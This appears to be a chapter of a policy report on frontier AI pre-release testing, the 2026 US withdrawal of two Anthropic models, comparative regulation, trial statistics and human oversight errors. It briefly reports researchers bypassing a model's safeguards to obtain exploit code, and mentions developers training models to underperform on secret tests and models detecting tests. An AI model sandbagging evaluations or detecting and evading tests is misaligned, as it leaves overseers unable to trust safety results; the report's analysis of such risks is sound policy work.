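### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and choose a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

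The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some accounts miss this, including The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, which describes the period as 30 days before release. It also reports that a draft Trump rejected in May would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft's 90 days as a maximum and names only two notable changes, the shorter period and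 a consulting role for the commerce secretary. Dropping a mandatory review would surely have been more notable than either, so the review in the draft may also have been voluntary.

The administration finished the framework in August but kept it secret. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and that participation is voluntary. An official told CBS News that the document was complete but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the metrics and start date were also undisclosed. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and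 in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some basic facts that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company can still share its model with foreign governments. Restrictions on sharing would matter a great deal to the British institute, whose work depends on early access to American models.

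The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models. These centres have secure facilities, and their funding does not depend on the developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and officials would keep the final decision. This would add time to a process that may last only 30 days, but it would help with a problem in most of the US rules, which have the same body set the test and judge the results.

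### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

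On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off access for everyone. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

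The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. If so, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but had not gained access to any ability that made Fable unusually dangerous.

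Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, and the government has not published its evidence. But the sequence of events is odd whichever side's account is right. US officials helped test the safeguards before launch. Three days after launch, another company's finding led to the model's withdrawal. The government's testers then praised the original safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

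The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a power to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But Fable's users receive only answers, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

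The department might reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay, this reply is unpersuasive because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

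### Is this a licensing system?

Section 3(c) of the White House order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Critics cite the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The centre is left-leaning, but *What Should Be Done* (2026),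 from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice.

The June withdrawal was politically a "stark contradiction" of the order, as the Center for American Progress calls it, but the two are legally compatible. Section 3(c) says only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves departments' existing authority. The Commerce Department relied on export law, so the disclaimer didn't protect Anthropic. Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system without a basis in statute, but Anthropic lost the use of its best models for 18 days and got them back by negotiating with the government.

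The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 can fairly be called licensing, but it is less clear that a licensing system exists. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems closer to the truth. Under that arrangement, a company may need permission without being able to find out how to qualify for it. A driverless car company in California, by contrast, knows which permit it needs, what it has to submit and how to demand a hearing.

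### Laws in Europe, Britain, Australia and the US states

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and to assess and reduce the risks. As with most high-risk systems, the developer does the testing. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 also agree to use independent evaluators in many cases and to send the AI Office a report on each model.

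The AI Office does not approve releases, but since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, ask developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers that refuse. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American export order, these powers come from a law written for AI models, and a developer can challenge a fine in court.

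Britain relies on agreements with companies, and its institute has tested many leading models. No British law requires a company to hand over a model or wait for the results. Australia has a proposed law on independent evaluation, but it cannot hold back a model unless parliament passes it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so the closest equivalent to a passing standard is one the company sets itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill New York's legislature first passed would also have barred companies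 from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could expose a company that skips the tests it has promised to run. But companies release models every few months, so with annual audits, auditors may not examine a model until millions of people have used it.

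| | Testing before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary, by CAISI and under the 2026 framework | Export controls, on a doubtful legal basis |
| European Union | Developer must evaluate models with systemic risk | AI Office can ask for restriction or withdrawal, and fine a developer that refuses |
| Britain | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | None under AI law |
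| California | Developer follows its own published framework | No approval needed |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer follows its own published framework | No approval needed |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Developer's own framework, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | No approval needed |

Only the US federal government and the EU can therefore do much to keep a model off the market, and neither has to wait for the model to fail a test. Such powers are uncommon elsewhere. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

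### Should the tests be compulsory?

The best argument for mandatory testing is that some releases cannot be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because the model ran on computers under its control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer then loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Defenders can use a test after release to learn what to prepare for, but only a test beforehand can keep a dangerous model from spreading. Qiao and colleagues also recommend testing against preset thresholds before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

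A voluntary system is also weakest where the danger is greatest. A careful company will probably accept testing anyway, while one that is short of money or rushing to catch a rival can decline. People harmed by a cyberattack have no say in that choice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement, it creates a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous, which a workable compulsory system would need.

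Those who want testing to stay voluntary worry that a government could misuse the power to block a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and later extend to a model's political content. Supporters of voluntary testing also object to delay, because security teams need the best models to find flaws before attackers do, and a slow American review would help Chinese competitors that do not face one.

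The tests may also be too crude a basis for deciding whether a model should be available. Anthropic argued in June that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over one narrow technique would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A rule like this would be more sensible than requiring models to be immune to jailbreaks, though companies should not be the only ones scoring them.

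The worry about political leverage is serious, but keeping the tests voluntary does not remove it. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 without a published standard, a deadline or a right of appeal. Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. A law could require officials to give reasons and decide within a fixed time, and a court could then check whether they had done so.

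The strongest case is for a narrow testing requirement that covers models whose weights the developer plans to publish, once they approach a dangerous level of ability. An American law would reduce the danger but not remove it, because it could not bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights in China. For models that stay on a company's own servers, a legal power to order a withdrawal quickly might provide most of the same protection with less delay. In either case, evidence that a model can do something dangerous is a much better basis for a decision than a test that finds no danger, which may mean only that the testers ran out of time or that the model detected the test.

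## How large and how long a trial must be

An office that tries out a tool on ordinary claims can calculate what a given number of claims will prove, though this is usually not much for rare errors. By contrast, nobody can say how many attempts would be enough to show that a frontier model cannot do something dangerous.

Suppose the benefits office runs a supervised live trial on all 100 of its weekly claims. The system mistakenly flags about 19 claims a week, but most of these mistakes only cause a short delay. The office worries more about serious errors, which it defines as mistaken flags that leave someone without money for more than a month. After six months and 2,600 claims, it has found none.

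### What a clean record proves

Under the rule of three, if no serious error occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, a trial with no serious errors would be even less likely.

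After six months and 2,600 claims without a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1 in 870. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. If a national agency used the tool on a million claims a year, a rate of 1 in 870 would mean about 1,150 serious errors annually. Another six months without a serious error would bring the total to 5,200 claims and lower the bound to about 1 in 1,730. A single serious error during the first six months would have raised the bound to about 1 in 550.

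The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula for small early trials, where researchers may want a different level. At 80% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 1.6, so the same 2,600 claims give a bound of about 1 in 1,600. An office that reports this lower bound should also report the confidence level.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The bounds for small groups are much weaker. If 5% of claimants are deaf, six months of claims include only 130 from deaf people, and a clean record gives a bound of 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The office would need ten years to reach 1 in 870 for deaf claimants, unless it included deaf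 people's claims from other offices.

A short trial with no serious failures can be weak evidence that a system is safe. Waymo reported in 2026 that its driverless cars in Atlanta had been in no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, over a distance in which human drivers would have averaged about 1.2 such crashes. Human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

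The rule also assumes that the office would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A claimant who is evicted may never complain to the benefits office, so the office would have to contact people whose payments it had delayed.

Errors are also not always independent. If the tool misreads a new medical form, it may wrongly flag everyone who submits one, and thousands of good results on the old form would not have revealed the problem.

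### Comparing the tool with the clerks

The office also wants to know whether its clerks make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. Suppose clerks working alone make the wrong decision about whether to investigate in 10% of claims, and the office hopes the tool will reduce this to 8%. The tool alone would be wrong about 20% of the time, so it can help only if the clerks dismiss most of its mistaken flags.

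The fairest test assigns each claim at random to one of two arms, with the tool or without it. The number of claims needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the error rate without the tool (0.10) and p₂ is the hoped-for rate with it (0.08). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance that the trial would find a difference if the tool made none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the trial would detect a real fall to 8%. Each arm needs about 3,200 claims. At 100 claims a week, split between the arms, the trial would take 64 weeks, which is longer than the EU allows outside a sandbox, even with an extension.

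| Error rate with the tool (10% without it) | Claims needed in each arm | Length at 100 claims a week |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 13,500 | 270 weeks |
| 8% | 3,200 | 64 weeks |
| 7% | 1,350 | 27 weeks |
| 5% | 430 | 9 weeks |

A six-month trial at one office can therefore detect a large improvement but will probably miss a modest one. Five similar offices could together finish the 64-week trial in 13 weeks.

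If the tool saves a lot of time, the office may need to show only that the tool raises the error rate by no more than two percentage points, not that it reduces errors. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the true error rate with the tool is 8%, the test needs only about 800 claims in each arm, or 16 weeks. The office has to choose the margin beforehand, because otherwise it could pick one the tool happened to meet.

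The formula assumes that the error rates stay constant, that the office learns the right answer for every claim and tests the result only once, at the end, and that the claims are independent. The last assumption is a problem because each clerk handles many claims. A clerk who sees flags on half of them may also start to read the other half differently.

To avoid that, the office could give the tool to some clerks and not others, but the number of clerks would then limit how much it could learn. If individual clerks' error rates typically differ from the average by three percentage points, ten clerks in each arm could never provide more information than about 1,000 independent claims, however long the trial lasted. The office could remove much of this problem by having each clerk use the tool in some months and not in others, although habits might carry over.

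Amsterdam's live trial of Smart Check, with nearly 1,600 applications, was small by these standards. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If about 15% of men were wrongly flagged, close to the shares in the city's earlier tests, then about 18% of women were. A trial would need roughly 2,000 men and 2,000 women to reliably detect a gap of that size. The city was right to take the result seriously, but the trial was too small to establish how biased the model was.

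### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

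That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 80% power that its death rate was 20% lower than the human rate. Even that figure may be too low, because the calculation treats the human death rate as exact and constant, when it is an estimate that changes over time.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before launch by test driving alone. They used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would average only about 0.04 reported injuries over the 50,000 miles that California requires at each testing stage.

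Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding more than 4 million a week, so it must have passed RAND's figure of 275 million in July. This does not settle the question of deaths, because the RAND figure applies only to a record without any and uses a national death rate for all roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not freeways. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. By RAND's formula, showing that a fleet had halved the national death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles.

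Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is already strong. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The gap is so large that a few hundred million miles are more than enough to establish it. But Waymo drove most of those miles after launch, so they do not show that a company can get such evidence beforehand.

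An independent study reached a similar conclusion on less serious crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

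Simulation can also reduce the number of road miles needed, especially to reject a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Detecting a crash rate that high takes far fewer than 275 million miles.

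Approving a good system through simulation is harder, because the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. An earlier simulation of the same software, *TeraSim* (2025), ran about 6,000 test drives and also found a very high crash rate. But it gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it could not reveal crashes caused by failing to see a pedestrian. A low crash rate in that test would therefore have been weak evidence that the car as a whole was safe.

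### Late and missing answers

If an investigation takes eight weeks, a 26-week trial will end with answers for only about the first 18 weeks of claims. The clean record then covers 1,800 claims rather than 2,600, and the bound rises to 1 in 600. The unresolved claims may also be the most complicated, where the tool is most likely to be wrong. The office should stop adding claims at the end of the trial but keep following the existing ones for a fixed period. If some are still unresolved after that, it can count them all as errors and check whether its conclusion still holds.

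Other results are missing because nobody collects them. The tool leaves about 77 claims a week unflagged, of which about one is seriously wrong. If the office investigates ten of the 77 at random each week, it will check 260 in six months and find only three or four that are seriously wrong, too few for a good estimate of how many the tool misses. A larger sample would give a better estimate, but it would put more people through an investigation that nothing in their claims had prompted.

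The investigators' answers can also be unreliable. Amsterdam admitted that its "investigation worthy" label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports. An investigator who knows that the tool flagged a claim may look harder for something wrong. The best remedy is for two investigators to judge the same sample of claims without knowing which ones the tool flagged. If they disagree on 10% of the sample, the office should give little weight to a two-percentage-point difference between the arms.

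Missing answers can also distort the baseline. Human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes to the police, while driverless car companies must report even some very minor ones. The IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Comparing the raw counts would have made Waymo look much worse than it was. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it investigated every decision made with the tool but relied on appeals to find errors clerks made without it.

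### Unrepresentative sites

Testing more claims from the same office does not help if that office is unusual. Suppose the tool is wrong on 15% of disability claims and 5% of all others. Its error rate would be 7% at an office where disability claims are a fifth of the total, but 10% across a region where they are half. A larger trial at that office would estimate the 7% more precisely without revealing the region's higher rate.

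The agency can correct for this by calculating the error rate for each type of claim and weighting those rates by how common each type is where it will use the tool. Waymo similarly adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But weighting cannot make up for conditions that are missing from the data. The cities in Waymo's figures get little snow, so no adjustment can show how well its cars drive in it.

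The agency should therefore choose trial sites that differ from one another, including at least one where it expects the tool to perform poorly, and publish separate results for each. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this result comes from only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate across the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or fewer would change the result greatly.

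The time of year can distort results in the same way. If claims become simpler in spring, an office that used clerks alone in winter and the tool in spring would credit the tool with the resulting drop in errors. A comparator that runs at the same time prevents this, because easier claims reduce errors in both arms. But a trial run only in spring would not show how the tool performs during a winter rush, which is a good reason not to fit the whole trial into a few weeks, even at many offices.

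### Stopping when the results look good

An office that checks its results every month and stops as soon as the tool is ahead may mistake luck for a real effect. If the tool makes no difference, a single test at the end will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If the office tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

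The simplest remedy is to fix the number of claims in advance and test the result once. An office that wants to be able to finish early can plan a few interim tests and set a stricter standard for each. With five tests, requiring significance at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall chance of a false finding near 5%. To limit harm, the office should also decide beforehand how many serious errors will end the trial, and stop as soon as it reaches that number, even if the comparison is unfinished.

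Restarting the count has a similar effect. A tool with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 870 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,600 claims without a serious error. But if the office dismisses each error as exceptional and restarts the count, the tool will eventually complete 2,600 claims in a row without one.

An office can also run the full trial and then choose the most flattering measure. By the city's figures, Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports explains that when the true rate of problems differs between groups, making a model fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another.

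Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That reason is defensible, but an office has to choose its measure before it sees the results. A written plan should name the main measure, the comparator, the pass mark, the groups to examine and the rule for stopping. Waymo follows part of this approach for deaths. It has already published the human rates it will compare itself against, and it plans to make the comparison once a power calculation indicates that it has enough miles.

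### Changes to the model

If the vendor updates the tool halfway through a six-month trial, the office has 1,300 claims for each version. The bound for the version it will launch is then about 1 in 430, unless the office can show that the two versions behave alike. The easiest remedy is to freeze the model, its settings and the flagging threshold until the trial ends. If a dangerous fault forces a change, the office should record the date and restart the count.

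Freezing a product during a trial is less practical when it improves every few weeks. Waymo's crash figures combine many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. The combined figures are a reasonable way to judge the service as a whole, but a good average cannot prove that the latest release is safe, so Waymo tests each new release separately against acceptance criteria.

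After launch, an office can greatly reduce the work of retesting by keeping a file of claims with known answers, including ordinary claims. It runs the old and new versions of the system on the same 2,600 claims, and investigators can concentrate on those where the flags differ, which may number only 40. The vendor should not have access to the file, and the office has to update it as the claims change.

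The retest has to cover more than the fault the vendor was trying to fix. Amsterdam's model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the gap widened when the city reweighted the training data to reduce bias by nationality.

A retest on stored claims is probably enough if the new version only corrects a date format. But if it doubles the number of flags or starts giving reasons for them, the clerks may treat the flags differently, so the office needs another live trial with a comparator. The office and the vendor should agree before launch on which changes will require a new live trial, because once the tool is in daily use both will have good reasons to call every update minor.

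## What human supervisors catch during a trial

Suppose the tool raises about 19 mistaken flags in an ordinary week, and the benefits clerks dismiss 13 and send the other six to an investigator. Although a person has checked every flag, six people with valid claims are still waiting for their money.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for human supervisors. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance. In a trial, that review often means checking a sample of finished cases.

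| | What the supervisor sees | Time to act | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | One output at a time, usually with the file behind it | Minutes, if the workload allows | Plausible mistakes, and cases the system left out |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The system at work | Seconds in a car, longer in an office | Rare failures after a long quiet period |
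| Later review of a sample | Finished cases, sometimes with their outcomes | As long as the reviewer needs | Errors outside the sample; for the rest, the harm may already be done |

### Approving every output

Human approval can work very well. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who knows what the patient takes can easily spot a garbled drug name. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

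Doctors did much worse in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, according to epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

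Edits do not prove that a supervisor's checking was useful. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients, then drafted medical notes and a message for each patient. Experienced doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing the drafts than a full consultation had taken in an earlier study. They judged that 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically, but independent doctors who rated the notes showed no clear preference for the edited versions.

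Approval also takes time that an office may not have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the chance that an output is wrong and d is the chance that the reviewer notices. If V grows faster than the reviewers' time, d falls. The benefits clerks catch 13 of 19 mistaken flags a week, or 68%. If the number of flags doubled, with 38 of them mistaken, and the hurried clerks caught only 34% of the mistakes, 25 would get through each week instead of six.

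Staff who review only the cases an AI tool flags cannot catch errors in the cases it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of cases in SNAP, the US food benefits programme. Even when the AI caught every error of the types it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 27 when staff also did ordinary reviews.

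### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it, can lead a clerk to refer a sound claim because the tool flagged it (an error of commission) or pass a suspicious claim because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). One way to measure errors of commission, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to count how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement.

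*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office setting. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate got 76% right.

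The chatbot's wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers' accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of hard questions right with a chatbot that was never wrong. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), so they had little basis for deciding when to trust it. The test was artificial, since Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up and 37% failed an attention check. A benefits clerk with the claimant's file open should do better, though staff in a busy office can be inattentive too.

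Showing reviewers the evidence behind an AI's answer doesn't always help them catch its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. If a benefits tool quoted a bank statement beside each flag, reviewers might find its correct flags more useful but be less likely to reject its mistaken ones.

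Experienced supervisors catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

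*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

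Sceptical supervisors do not guarantee a good result either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on scans that an AI or another person had read first. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the error was the AI's. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

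Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide the broadest evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average can predict the result in a particular office.

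*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* shows the same pattern in kidney medicine. Clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. In this trial, the AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a correct answer, so their main problem was probably rejecting or failing to use good advice.

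### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if it failed, the same arrangement as under California's first testing permit. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

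The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to make an emergency stop only if that would prevent a crash altogether. Otherwise it relied on the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

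The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It also faulted Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.

The finding on complacency matters most for other trials. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. A monitor may therefore become less reliable as the system improves and everyone involved grows more confident.

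Uber had also removed protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided the collision in 17. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Their occasional checks over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

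When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two operators in each car, kept the Volvo braking system on and limited the speed to 25 miles per hour. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes are much better than telling operators to concentrate harder, because they offer some protection even when an operator isn't paying attention.

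A manager who monitors the benefits tool has hours to act instead of seconds, but could become complacent in the same way. She would probably notice if the weekly flags jumped from 23 to 60, but would be much less likely to notice if the tool began misreading one kind of medical form, because the total might barely change.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

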